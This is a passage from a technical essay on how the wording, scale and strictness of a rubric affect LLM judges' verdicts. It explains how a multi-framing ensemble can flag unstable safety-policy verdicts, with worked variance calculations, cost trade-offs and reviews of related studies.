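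Another of GPT-5's contradictions illustrates the difficulty. A response about stealing from a charity suggested setting up a fake one and soliciting on social media. GPT-5 answered "no" when asked whether the response provided concrete guidance and "no" when asked whether it avoided such guidance. Those answers are just about defensible if "avoid" demands more than not providing, but the reasons are indefensible because GPT-5 called the response vague in the first and called the same advice specific and actionable in the second.

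Loose opposites can also distort the measured lean. When a text falls between the two descriptions, the correct answer to both questions is "no", and "yes" to both is never correct. Some of the OpenAI judges' lean toward "no" may therefore come from reading the questions literally, but that can't explain why the larger Llama models say "yes" to both. It also can't explain why GPT-5 contradicted itself on 5.6% of the truthfulness cases, where the second question only adds the word "not". Opposite questions in an ensemble should be exact negations of this kind.

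### The order and labels of the scores

A judge that gives scores from 1 to 5 works from a list that describes each score. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) started with the descriptions listed from 1 to 5, then reversed the order, shuffled it, or replaced the digits with letter grades or Roman numerals. Separately, they added a reference answer marked as worth 5. The table gives the share of scores that changed on the largest of their four datasets, which has 2,780 responses.

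| Change | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral Small 24B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order from 5 to 1 | 23.6% | 24.2% | 28.6% | 46.2% | 31.0% |
| Shuffled order | 22.6% | 30.9% | 26.1% | 34.9% | 28.0% |
| Letter grades | 18.2% | 19.9% | 25.1% | 30.5% | 25.4% |
| Roman numerals | 16.5% | 19.5% | 28.9% | 33.0% | 21.8% |
| Reference answer worth 5 | 45.5% | 39.0% | 37.6% | 36.5% | 35.4% |

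These flip rates aren't corrected for rerun noise. Li and colleagues ran the judges at temperature zero but don't report how often scores changed on an identical rerun. Yorke found that GPT-4.1 changed about 21% of its outcomes on an identical rerun at that temperature. The two studies used different tasks, so we can't subtract one figure from the other, but much of the GPT-4o column could be noise. Qwen3-8B's 46.2% for a reversed list is harder to attribute to noise. Most of the changes were small. When the order was reversed, GPT-4o's changed scores moved by an average of 1.2 points, and its correlation with human scores went from 0.57 to 0.58.

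The last row adds a reference answer, which the original prompt didn't have. This gives the judge new information, so the row doesn't measure an equivalent rewrite. For most of the judges, the addition improved agreement with human scores.

The score attached to a reference answer is a more worrying influence. Li and colleagues became interested in it when they were grading a financial-advice assistant and found that adding one example of a 4-point answer shifted the scores of unrelated answers. In their experiment, reference answers scored from 1 to 4 moved the scores given by DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen judges toward the reference's own score. The text of the reference changed along with its score, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the score.

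Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, isolated the effect of a score's position in the rubric. They gave each of six judges ten orderings of a five-point rubric, arranged so that every score appeared twice in every position. A judge unaffected by position would pick each one 20% of the time. On two datasets with human ratings, GPT-OSS-20B picked the score listed first 26% to 28% of the time, while Gemma-3-27B picked the one listed last 29% to 31% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B picked each position about equally often. So a fixed order can favor high scores with one judge and low scores with another.

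Telling the judges to ignore the order made almost no difference. Adding worked examples for both ends of the scale reduced the position effect by about a third. Averaging over several orderings cancels the effect, but it improved agreement with human scores mainly for strongly biased judges. For the judges that improved, three different orderings gave about two thirds of the gain from ten. Repeating one fixed order ten times gave only 8% of that gain, because greedy decoding returned nearly the same score each time.

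When Xu and colleagues replaced the fixed order with an average over ten orderings, the answer rated best of four also changed on 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of those changes are probably broken ties, since several answers can share the top whole-number score under a fixed order, and averaging separates them.

### Changing the numbers on the scale

Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, kept the prompt fixed and changed only the scale. Five recent models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on 16 scales. The scales had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, allowed whole numbers or decimals, and either included negative numbers or did not. To compare them, Jo and colleagues converted each score $r$ on a scale from $a$ to $b$ into

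$$z = \frac{r - a}{b - a}$$

and divided the result into a low, a middle and a high third. Changing one feature of the scale moved $z$ by about 0.10 on average and put roughly 20% of texts in a different third. A detailed rubric didn't reduce the effect.

Some of this is unavoidable rounding. A text at $z = 0.3$ scores 3 out of 10, in the low third, but the nearest option on a three-point scale is the middle one. Noise presumably contributed too, because the models ran at their providers' default or recommended sampling settings.

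Toxicity scores were the most sensitive, especially to negative numbers. Jo and colleagues cite an experiment by Schwarz and colleagues (1991) that suggests why. People used the lower half of a scale less often when it ran from −5 to +5 than when it ran from 0 to 10. The low end suggested the opposite of the quality when it was −5, but only the absence of the quality when it was 0. Toxicity, unlike sentiment, has no natural opposite, so it isn't obvious what a score of −5 would mean. Using negative numbers may therefore slightly change what is being measured, even though the prompts defined both ends of the scale.

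The range also affects accuracy. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that across six benchmarks, judges' scores agreed most closely with human scores on a scale from 0 to 5 and least closely on one from 0 to 10.

### Strict, flexible and disapproving rubrics

Instructions about strictness are different because they can change what the rubric requires. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) added one of two instructions to a default prompt. The strict instruction was to fail a criterion if its evidence was implicit, ambiguous or partial. The flexible one was to accept different wording with the same meaning. Six judges checked research reports and records of coding agents against one criterion at a time, which people had already labelled as met or not met.

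The study measures balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on met criteria and on unmet ones. The table shows how balanced accuracy on the coding records changes relative to the default prompt, with the judges ordered from strongest to weakest on that task.

| Judge | Flexible | Strict | Standard deviation between reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | −2.5 | −9.2 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −8.1 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
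| GLM-5.1 | −4.1 | −4.6 | 0.6 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | +1.8 | +2.8 | 0.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −5.6 | +8.5 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −5.2 | +11.8 | 1.1 |

Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker judges are more sensitive to the prompt. The evidence is mixed, since Kimi K2.6 is the strongest of the six judges and its score moved by 9.2 points. The sample is also small, at a fifth of the benchmark. If it has the usual share of unmet criteria, it contains only about 29 of them in coding. The score averages four categories, so one changed verdict on an unmet criterion moves it by almost 2 points. On the research reports, where the sample was larger, no change exceeded 4 points.

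The direction of a change in accuracy may be more informative than its size, because the human labels stayed the same while the instruction moved the judge's threshold. A judge that improves under the strict instruction was probably too lenient before, and one that gets worse was probably strict enough already. The annotators had accepted clear paraphrases but required every mandatory condition to be met. The flexible instruction partly restates this rule, and the default prompt for research reports already contained that instruction. Adding it to that prompt is therefore close to an equivalent rewrite, and it changed accuracy by at most 2.5 points.

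A rubric's tone might shift a judge's threshold even without an explicit instruction to be stricter or more lenient. Pol and Xie (2025), in *The Effect of Rubric Language on Essay Scoring Accuracy in LLMs*, had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash grade ten American history essays that experts had already scored from 0 to 6. Each model used the original rubric, an affirming version and a deficit-oriented version that stressed shortcomings. Scores given with the original rubric matched the human scores exactly about 74% of the time. The average score was 0.2 points above the human average with the affirming version and 1.2 points below it with the deficit-oriented one.

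A drop of 1.2 points is a fifth of the scale, but the experiment used only ten essays. Pol and Xie checked the rewrites with a program that compares the meanings of sentences numerically, and kept those with a similarity of at least 0.95. A high similarity score doesn't establish that two rubrics set the same pass mark. "Award the point if the essay gives evidence" and "withhold the point unless the evidence is adequate" are similar sentences, but the second is stricter. The experiment suggests that tone matters, though some of the effect could come from a change in the pass mark that the program missed.

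### Which changes should matter

For the bank's judge, the changes might look like this.

| Change | Example | Should the verdict change? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact negation | "Does the reply not break this policy?" | No, after a program reverses the answer |
| Loose opposite | "Is this reply fine?" | Possibly, because a permitted reply can still be poor |
| Order or labels of the scores | The list runs from 5 to 1, or from v to i | No |
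| Negative numbers | −5 to 5 replaces 0 to 10 | Possibly, if the low end now means something else |
| Tone | "Pass replies that stay general" becomes "Fail replies that don't stay general" | No |
| Strictness | "Be strict. If in doubt, answer 'violation'." | Yes, on doubtful replies |

Adding "Be strict" lowers the judge's threshold for calling a reply a violation, so it should only flip verdicts from pass to violation. If a reply was a violation under the ordinary instruction but passes under the strict one, noise or an error changed the verdict.

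## How a multi-framing ensemble works, step by step

A multi-framing ensemble runs one judge on each case several times, each time with a different wording of the same rubric, and compares the verdicts. If the verdicts vary more than they do when the same wording is rerun, the case needs a closer look.

1. Write $K$ framings of the rubric and the question.
2. Check that they all require the same thing.
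3. Send the case to the judge $R$ times under each framing.
4. Turn all the answers to one direction, so that "yes, this reply is permitted" counts as "no violation".
5. Combine the answers into one verdict, for example by majority vote.
6. Calculate an instability score, which is how much the answers vary between framings after subtracting noise.
7. Flag the case if the score is above a threshold set on labelled cases.

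The bank would write and check its framings and set its threshold once, then repeat steps 3 to 7 for every reply.

The framings should use different kinds of rewording. In the experiment by Weng and colleagues, moving exceptions within the rubric affected DeepSeek V3.2's verdicts, but substituting synonyms hardly did, so five framings that differed only in synonyms would have exposed almost no instability.

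People have to do the check in step 2. The tool that Weng and colleagues released tests only whether a rewrite has a suitable length, differs from the original and contains the verdict words. It doesn't check the meaning, so they added human annotators for their study. That was expensive because every case had its own rewrites, whereas the bank needs only one set for its whole policy.

Step 5 can change how strict the judge is. Microsoft's *Grader* documents a tool that combines scores from several models by taking the mean, the median, a majority vote or the minimum. Under the minimum, one failing score fails the case. Suppose ten framings each wrongly call an acceptable reply a violation 5% of the time. If those errors were independent, this rule would reject about 40% of acceptable replies, so a majority vote is a safer default.

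To set the threshold, the bank would rank labelled cases by instability score and look for a cutoff below which few verdicts are wrong. It should then test the cutoff on other labelled cases. A useful cutoff exists only if instability predicts error well enough, which the next section covers. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) avoids the need for labels by ranking each case against a reference set of unlabelled ones. The resulting percentile is enough to decide which cases to review first, but it doesn't give the error rate at that level.

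### Splitting disagreement into noise and wording

Suppose the bank runs five framings four times each on the reply about people her age, with these invented results.

| Framing | "Violation" in four runs | Share $p_k$ | $p_k(1-p_k)$ | $(p_k-p)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prohibition | 4 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.1600 |
| Prohibition repeated | 4 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.1600 |
| Synonyms | 3 | 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0.0225 |
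| Changed syntax | 1 | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.1225 |
| Exception first | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.3600 |
| **Average** | | **0.60** | **0.075** | **0.165** |

If $p$ is the average of the shares, then

$$p(1-p) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} p_k(1-p_k)}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}(p_k-p)^2}_{\text{wording}}$$

The noise term equals $p$ minus the average of $p_k^2$, and the wording term equals the average of $p_k^2$ minus $p^2$, so they add up to $p - p^2 = p(1 - p)$. Here the total is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, of which 0.075 is noise and 0.165 is wording.

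With only four runs per framing, this split gives too much to wording. Five framings with exactly the same 60% chance of "violation" would still produce different counts, just as five people tossing a coin four times rarely all get the same number of heads. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, derive the correction. It first scales up the noise, because a few runs understate it, and then removes the part of the noise that leaked into the wording term:

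$$\text{noise}_c = \frac{R}{R-1}\times \text{noise} = \frac{4}{3}\times 0.075 = 0.10$$

$$\text{wording}_c = \text{wording} - \frac{K-1}{KR}\times \text{noise}_c = 0.165 - \frac{4}{20}\times 0.10 = 0.145$$

Subtracting the corrected noise from the original total gives an approximate figure of 0.14. The exact figure is slightly higher because the small sample also understates the total, which should be 0.245.

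The corrected wording term can serve as the instability score in step 6. Multiplying it by $2K/(K-1)$ gives the case's excess flip rate. Here that is 36 percentage points, because two runs disagree 56% of the time when they use different framings and 20% of the time when they use the same one.

The 0.145 applies only to these five framings. If the bank treats them as a random sample of all the ways to word its policy, the estimate rises by a factor of $K/(K-1)$, to 0.18.

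Feng and colleagues tested the correction on a Qwen judge by sending it identical prompts under different labels, so the true effect of wording was zero. With two runs per prompt, the estimated effect was 0.041 before correction and −0.005 after. (Their measure is twice the one used here.) In another test, the correction changed which judge looked more sensitive to wording. Qwen3.6's score fell from 0.025 to 0.005, while Gemma 3's fell only from 0.019 to 0.018. This reversal is well supported for the 50 items they tested but less certain for other items.

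A score from 20 answers is still rough. If all five framings had the same 60% chance of returning "violation", Feng and colleagues' variance formula implies that the corrected score would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.04. The reply's score of 0.145 is far outside that range, but a threshold of 0.03 would flag many cases because of sampling noise alone.

### What disagreement means for each kind of framing

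The split above assumes that all the framings are equivalent rewrites, so disagreement among them means that the verdict depends on the form of the policy. An ensemble can also include opposite questions and deliberately strict or lenient versions, but disagreement means something different for each.

**Opposite questions** expose a judge's tendency to agree with or reject whatever the question proposes. Let $a$ be the share of "yes" answers to "Does the reply break this policy?" and $b$ the share to "Does the reply not break this policy?" A consistent judge has $a + b = 1$. The judge leans toward "yes" if the sum is above 1 and toward "no" if it is below 1. After step 4, the average share of "violation" verdicts is $(a + 1 - b)/2$, so an equal lean on both questions cancels out. It doesn't cancel if four framings ask one question and only one asks the opposite.

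Balancing the questions this way can produce ties. Feng and colleagues found this when they balanced for a similar bias, the effect of the order in which two answers appear. Their vote used four calls, two with each answer shown first. When they lowered Qwen3.6's temperature from 1 to 0, the share of exact two-to-two ties rose from 19% to 39%. In nearly all of the ties at temperature 0, the judge had picked the answer shown first in every call. Breaking ties with a coin toss instead of abstaining changed the estimated effect of the lower temperature on accuracy by almost 10 percentage points. The bank therefore needs a rule for ties before the judge is run.

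Asking opposite questions also doesn't help if the judge can't handle reversals. When Bagaria and colleagues reversed a medical criterion, their judge reversed its verdict in at most a third of cases. An ensemble with that failure rate would flag most cases, whether the judge or the reversed criteria caused the failures.

**Strict and lenient versions** show where a case lies relative to two thresholds. If the judge finds a violation only under the strict version, the reply lies between the two thresholds, and the judge may have applied both versions correctly. A violation found only under the lenient version must be noise or an error. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) rightly measures agreement over five identical calls separately from agreement across conservative, neutral and permissive rules. But it treats agreement across the three rules as robustness, although a judge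 that fails a doubtful response only under the conservative rule may just be following its instructions.

Pooling the answers to all these wordings in one vote makes the result hard to interpret. The example here uses three equivalent rewrites, one opposite question, one strict version and one lenient version. The answers are invented, and the answer to the opposite question is already reversed so that it can be compared with the others.

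| Case | Three equivalent rewrites | Opposite question | Strict | Lenient | Pooled vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 violation, 1 no violation | violation | violation | violation | 5 to 1 |
| B | 3 violation | no violation | violation | violation | 5 to 1 |
| C | 3 violation | violation | violation | no violation | 5 to 1 |

The pooled vote is the same for all three cases, although in case A the verdict depends on the phrasing, in case B the judge leans toward "yes", and in case C there may be nothing wrong. The pooled vote also depends on how many framings of each kind the bank includes. For every judge that Weng and colleagues tested, switching from the strict policy to the lenient one changed far more verdicts than any equivalent rewrite did, so including both policies in one vote would hide the effect of wording. It is better to calculate the verdict and the instability score from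 equivalent rewrites, and to report the lean and the position between thresholds separately.

### How an ensemble misses an unstable verdict

All the framings in an ensemble can agree by luck. Suppose a share $q$ of all equivalent wordings would give the opposite verdict, and the judge has no noise. If the bank picks $K$ wordings independently, the chance that they all agree is

$$q^K + (1-q)^K$$

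| Share of wordings with the other verdict | $K = 3$ | $K = 5$ | $K = 10$ | $K = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 10% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 20% | 52% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 50% | 25% | 6% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |

When a fifth of wordings would reverse the verdict, five framings miss the instability about a third of the time and ten miss it 11% of the time. Getting below 5% takes 14 framings. Misses matter less when only 5% of wordings would reverse the verdict ($q$ = 5%), because the other 95% agree.

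These figures are optimistic because real framings aren't independent. If the bank's ten framings were five pairs of near-copies, and the two framings in each pair always gave the same verdict, the chance of a miss at $q$ = 20% would be 33% rather than 11%. Framings written by one model in one session may well have this problem.

A small $K$ also makes the size of the wording effect hard to estimate. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, simulated 200 studies in which a judge scored 210 responses under three phrasings. The simulated judge had no noise, so reruns would have been perfectly consistent. The true variance due to phrasing was 0.175, and the estimates averaged 0.177, but their standard deviation was 0.183. Adding responses doesn't help much, because a harsh phrasing lowers all the scores together and the study still contains only three phrasings.

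### Choosing the number of framings and runs

More framings find more instability, while more runs measure it more precisely. Some providers return several answers to one prompt and charge for the prompt once. If $c_{\text{in}}$ is the cost of reading the prompt and $c_{\text{out}}$ the cost of writing one answer, then

$$\text{cost per case} = K\,(c_{\text{in}} + R\,c_{\text{out}})$$

*An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2* (Lail, 2026) lists GPT-5.4's April 2026 prices as \$2.50 per million input tokens and \$15 per million output tokens. The table applies those prices to a 3,000-token prompt and 100-token answers, and compares ways to use 20 answers to judge one reply. The noise column shows the standard deviation of the corrected wording score when every framing has the same 60% chance of returning "violation".

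| Framings × runs | Chance of a miss at $q$ = 20% | Noise in the wording score | Cost per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10 | 68% | 0.017 | 4.5 cents |
| 4 × 5 | 41% | 0.032 | 6.0 cents |
| 5 × 4 | 33% | 0.038 | 6.8 cents |
| 10 × 2 | 11% | 0.070 | 10.5 cents |
| 20 × 1 | 1% | cannot be calculated | 18.0 cents |

Running two framings ten times each measures those two precisely but gives almost no information about other framings. Running twenty framings once each reveals nearly all the disagreement, but without repeat runs, nobody can tell whether the wording or random noise caused it.

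The choice between more reruns and more framings should depend on the aim. Reruns are better for measuring a judge's average sensitivity to a fixed set of framings over $N$ cases. Feng and colleagues show that the smallest effect such a test can detect is proportional to $1/(R\sqrt{NK})$, where $R$ is the number of reruns and $K$ is the number of framings, so doubling $R$ halves it, while doubling $K$ lowers it by only about 30%. To find individual unstable verdicts, the bank needs more framings.

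The ensemble can save money by working in two stages. The judge first answers once under each of ten framings, then twice more under each only if the first answers disagree. If a fifth of replies reach the second stage, the average is 14 answers per reply rather than 20. The instability score should use only the second-stage answers. Replies reach that stage because their first answers disagreed, so including those answers would exaggerate the instability.

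Rerunning every case is often wasteful. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two models' answers to each of 50 prompts ten times at temperature zero. All ten verdicts matched on 40 prompts, and on the other ten, pairs of runs disagreed about a third of the time. A judge that returns a probability could help find the unstable cases. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports five passes with Jev, a model that gives the probability that a response meets a criterion. Under each of three framings, the verdict changed between passes only on items with an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6. This result covers only reruns of the same framing, so verdicts might still change between framings on other items.

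Lowering the temperature reduces the need for reruns but can increase the effect of wording. Suppose one framing gives "violation" a token score 0.5 higher than "no violation", and another does the reverse. At a temperature of 1, the judge answers "violation" 62% of the time under the first framing and 38% under the second. The variance from noise is then 0.235, and the variance from wording is 0.015. At a temperature of 0.1, the shares are above 99% and below 1%, so the variance from noise falls to 0.007 and the variance from wording rises to 0.243. The total is 0.25 at both temperatures, but at the lower one almost all of it comes from wording.

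Feng and colleagues saw a similar shift in Qwen3.6. As the temperature dropped from 1 to 0, its noise fell from 0.354 to 0.006 and its corrected wording estimate rose from 0.011 to 0.054. The uncorrected estimate was 0.055 at both temperatures, so it would not have shown the change. The bank should therefore run the ensemble at the temperature it will use in practice and, as Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend, through the same software.

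### Framings that drift and answers nobody can read

A framing can pass the check in step 2 and still set a different standard. One sign is an unusual overall rate of violations. If the judge finds violations in about 20% of replies under each of four framings but in 35% under a fifth, the fifth may have lost part of the exception. It may also mean the same as the others but make the judge harsher. The rates alone can't show which is true, so someone has to reread the framing. They should fix it if it adds or drops a condition and otherwise keep it in the bank, because deleting framings merely for producing different verdicts would hide the instability.

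Unreadable answers can also hide disagreement. Microsoft's tool drops any judge that fails or returns an invalid answer and combines the rest. Suppose three of the bank's framings return "violation" and two return text that the program can't parse. Dropping those two makes the case look unanimous, though the full result might have been three to two.

A judge's unreadable outputs aren't necessarily spread randomly across questions. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark 210 short answers to 15 science questions against checklists, and the program couldn't read the judge's output for 30 of them. Two questions accounted for 28 of those 30. With a pass mark of five out of ten, the judge's pass/fail accuracy was 92.8% when unreadable outputs were excluded, 85.2% when they were counted as failing grades and 79.5% when they were counted as errors.

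Feng and colleagues record an invalid answer as a separate outcome, so a framing that often breaks the output format raises the measured instability. This is reasonable for occasional failures, but 82% of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers on one of their benchmarks were invalid, and they analysed that result separately. For the bank, a cautious rule is to retry unreadable answers, then calculate the score twice, counting the remaining failures first as "violation" and then as "no violation". The bank flags the case if either score is above the threshold.

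### Repeated sampling and panels of models

Two common alternatives also collect several verdicts on one case, but they vary something other than the wording.

| Method | What varies | What stays fixed | What agreement can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling of one prompt | random draws | wording and model | a verdict that another wording would reverse |
| Multi-framing ensemble | wording and random draws | model | an error the judge makes under every wording |
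| Panel of different models | model and random draws | usually the wording | an effect of the shared wording, or a shared error |

Repeated sampling reduces noise and can improve accuracy. Lail had GPT-5.4 score each of four responses eight times and averaged the scores. This raised the share of prompts on which the best response won from 71.7% to 81.5%, at about five times the cost. Most of the benefit came from the first three runs. Ties counted as errors, and averaging cut them from 353 to 77, so some of the gain may come from breaking ties rather than better judgment.

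But a verdict that is stable across reruns can easily be wrong. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) ran one prompt ten times at a temperature of 0.7 and treated the share of votes for the winner as the judge's confidence. On a benchmark where one of two answers is objectively correct, GPT-4o's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 47 percentage points. Peng and colleagues point out that extra votes from the same judge can't correct an error it makes consistently.

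A panel can catch some of those errors because different models make partly different mistakes. In Microsoft's tool, every model receives the same rubric and instructions, so the panel doesn't test the wording. Models on a panel may also disagree because they have different thresholds, as the six safety judges did on financial advice. Rewriting the policy may not fix that.

Panels contain less independent evidence than their size suggests. If the errors of $n$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$, a common estimate of the number of independent votes is

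$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which means their votes carried as much information as 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family or the prompt style didn't remove the shared errors.

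Framings of one judge probably share even more of their errors. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, found an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. At 0.53, five framings would count as 1.6 independent votes, and even an unlimited number would count as fewer than 1.9. This suggests that a new wording improves a vote's accuracy less than a new model does, though the 0.53 figure isn't specific to rewordings of one judge. Weng and colleagues leave to future work whether voting across equivalent rubrics reduces instability without lowering accuracy.

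Correlated errors limit the ensemble's accuracy, but they don't prevent it from finding unstable verdicts. A case that the judge gets wrong under every framing raises the error correlation, but the framings can still produce different verdicts on other cases. To detect an unstable verdict, the framings only need to produce different verdicts on a case where the wording matters.

An evaluator who can afford it can vary models and framings together. On two benchmarks, Ba and colleagues gave each of five judges a standard rubric, a strict one and one that asked for evidence first, with the two candidate answers in both orders. They then fitted

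$$\text{logit}(p_{ijc}) = a_j q_i + b_j + \delta_c + \kappa_{jc} + \epsilon_{ijc}$$

where $p_{ijc}$ is the probability that judge $j$ gives to the first answer of item $i$ under condition $c$, and the logit is its log-odds. The term $q_i$ is the panel's underlying preference on that item, $a_j$ is how strongly the judge responds to it, and $b_j$ is the judge's general lean toward that answer. A condition's effect has a part shared by all judges, $\delta_c$, and a part specific to one judge, $\kappa_{jc}$. The remainder, $\epsilon_{ijc}$, is unexplained variation.

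This is close to the margin model with several judges, and it separates the effect of the strict rubric from the preference on the item. It shares the margin model's weakness of assuming that each condition shifts a judge's log-odds by the same amount on every item, so the estimated sensitivity is large only where the judge's predicted preference is weak. If one wording has an unusual effect on a single clear case, the model treats that effect as unexplained variation, and the sensitivity measure doesn't include it.

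## How well disagreement among framings predicts a wrong verdict

There is only indirect evidence on how well disagreement among framings predicts a wrong verdict. Weng and colleagues rewrote safety policies and counted how many verdicts changed, but they left voting across equivalent rubrics to future work. The closest studies rank verdicts by how likely they are to be wrong, but they mostly swap the order of two answers, make the rubric stricter, repeat one prompt or compare different models. None of them checks whether the verdicts that change across equivalent rewrites of a safety policy are the wrong ones, so their results can only suggest how well a multi-framing ensemble might do.

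### What a flag can catch

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bank's judge grades 2,000 replies under five equivalent framings, and the ensemble flags every reply on which the verdicts split. Rerunning the judge with the same framing always gives the same verdict, and the policy determines the correct verdict for every reply. The verdict depends on the wording for 160 of the replies, and each framing has a 50% chance of being wrong on any one of them.

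| Type of reply | Replies | Flagged | Wrong majority verdicts, flagged | Wrong majority verdicts, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right under every wording | 1,720 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Verdict depends on the wording | 160 | 150 | 75 | 5 |
| Wrong under every wording | 120 | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| **Total** | **2,000** | **150** | **75** | **125** |

Half of the flagged verdicts are wrong, compared with 10% of all verdicts, so the flag is informative. But it catches only 75 of the 200 errors. Adding framings would barely help, because even an unlimited number would flag only ten more replies, the remaining ones in the second row, and catch five more errors.

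Researchers usually summarise such a signal by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong verdict has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A useless score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Here the ensemble flags 37.5% of wrong verdicts and 4.2% of right ones, so

$$\text{AUROC} = 0.5 + \frac{0.375 - 0.042}{2} \approx 0.67$$

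The result depends heavily on the even chance of error in the second row. If each wording had only a one-in-five chance of error on those 160 replies, the ensemble would flag about 108 of them, but the majority would be wrong on only 9. Most flags would then mark replies that the majority had judged correctly. A flag shows that the verdict depends on the wording, but the combined verdict may still be right.

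### Ranking a panel's errors

Ba and colleagues turn their log-odds model of several judges into a risk score called SCUR (Structured Cross-fitted Uncertainty Risk). It combines three signals. $U$ is high when the panel's average probability is close to 50%. $C$ is high when a judge is uncertain or when its probability is far from what the other judges' answers predict. $S$ measures how far the model expects probabilities to move when the rubric or the order of the answers changes. The method converts each signal into a percentile $z$ among unlabelled reference cases and calculates

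$$\text{SCUR} = 1 - \big[(1-z^U)(1-z^C)(1-z^S)\big]^{1/3}$$

A case at the 98th, 97th and 83rd percentiles scored 0.955. Because the formula multiplies the terms, one extreme signal can be enough to produce a high score. In one comparison from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two chatbots' answers, all 17 judges picked the answer that the human label had rejected. That case scored 0.967 because it was at the very top for $S$, even though it was at only the 65th percentile for $U$ and the 48th for $C$.

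The researchers tested whether SCUR could pick out wrong majority verdicts on five benchmarks. The panels were wrong in 27% of cases on average. The table compares SCUR with two simpler signals, weighting each benchmark equally.

| Signal | AUROC | Wrong verdicts in the half with the lowest risk |
|---|---|---|
| Split in the panel's votes | 0.63 | 19.7% |
| Panel's average probability | 0.67 | 17.4% |
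| SCUR | 0.70 | 14.7% |

SCUR is a real improvement, but the table provides little evidence about rewording. Two of the benchmarks had only the original prompt, so SCUR had no $S$ signal there, and Chatbot Arena varied only the order of the answers. Only LLMBar and LLMEval² included the strict and evidence-first rubrics, and the strict one shifts the threshold by making any material error grounds for rejecting an answer. Their test sets had only 83 and 40 cases, and the second contained only about eight wrong verdicts. SCUR beat the next-best signal on these two benchmarks by 0.01 and 0.03, less than its own variation between random splits of the data.

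Varying the conditions may have helped. SCUR's gain in AUROC over the average probability was below 0.01 on the two benchmarks without variations, 0.02 on Chatbot Arena, and 0.03 and 0.08 on the two with different rubrics. But on the last two, SCUR used 30 answers per case, while each simpler signal used only the five from the original prompt. Averaging 30 answers might have produced much of the gain without any measure of sensitivity, and Ba and colleagues report no result for $S$ alone.

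The $S$ signal also overlaps with $U$. Because the model applies the same shift in log-odds to every case, $S$ is largest on cases that are already close to even.

Ba and colleagues compared cases on which the same judges had cast the same votes, so the split in the votes could not separate right verdicts from wrong ones. SCUR still had an average AUROC of 0.69, so probabilities contain information about errors that is missing from the verdicts alone. An ensemble should record these probabilities when the judge provides them.

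### Twenty repeats of one prompt

*Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review* (2026) tests a simpler signal, the share of runs that return the same score. Its pipeline, SURE, graded 46 students' answers to 130 questions from a programming course. Each of three small models scored every answer 20 times. The most common score became the grade, but if its share of the runs was below a threshold, the answer went to a person.

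The researchers tuned the threshold on the first assignment and used 0.7 for the other four, so a score stood only if at least 14 of 20 runs agreed on it. All 20 runs used the same prompt, so this was a test of repeated sampling, and its results can't show how well disagreement between wordings predicts errors.

On the first assignment, they varied the prompt by shuffling the rubric's criteria, telling the model to act as a strict, lenient, meticulous or sloppy grader, and translating the prompt into five other languages. None of these changes improved accuracy, and translation reduced it. Combining the three models worked better. This is mild evidence that varying the prompt helps little. But telling a grader to be strict or sloppy changes the standard, and the analysis measured how accurate the grades were, not how well disagreement predicted errors. Of these changes, shuffling the criteria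 is closest to what an ensemble needs, which is rewordings that keep the standard the same.

On the four test assignments, the three models together graded about 93% of answers correctly after review, similar to the human graders' 91% to 95%. GPT-5 nano reached 87% and GPT-4.1 nano 78%, because many of their wrong scores had high certainty and nobody reviewed them. For the three models together, review reduced the largest error in a student's assignment grade from 3.2 points to 0.4 on a ten-point scale.

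The abstract reports that SURE cut manual grading time by 40% to 90%. In the test, the combination that matched human accuracy usually saved 26% to 58%. Individual models sometimes saved over 80%, but partly because they left wrong scores unflagged. The test also simulated human review by replacing each flagged score with one that a human grader had already given. The correct score was the one most of those same graders had chosen, so review looks somewhat more accurate than it would with new graders.

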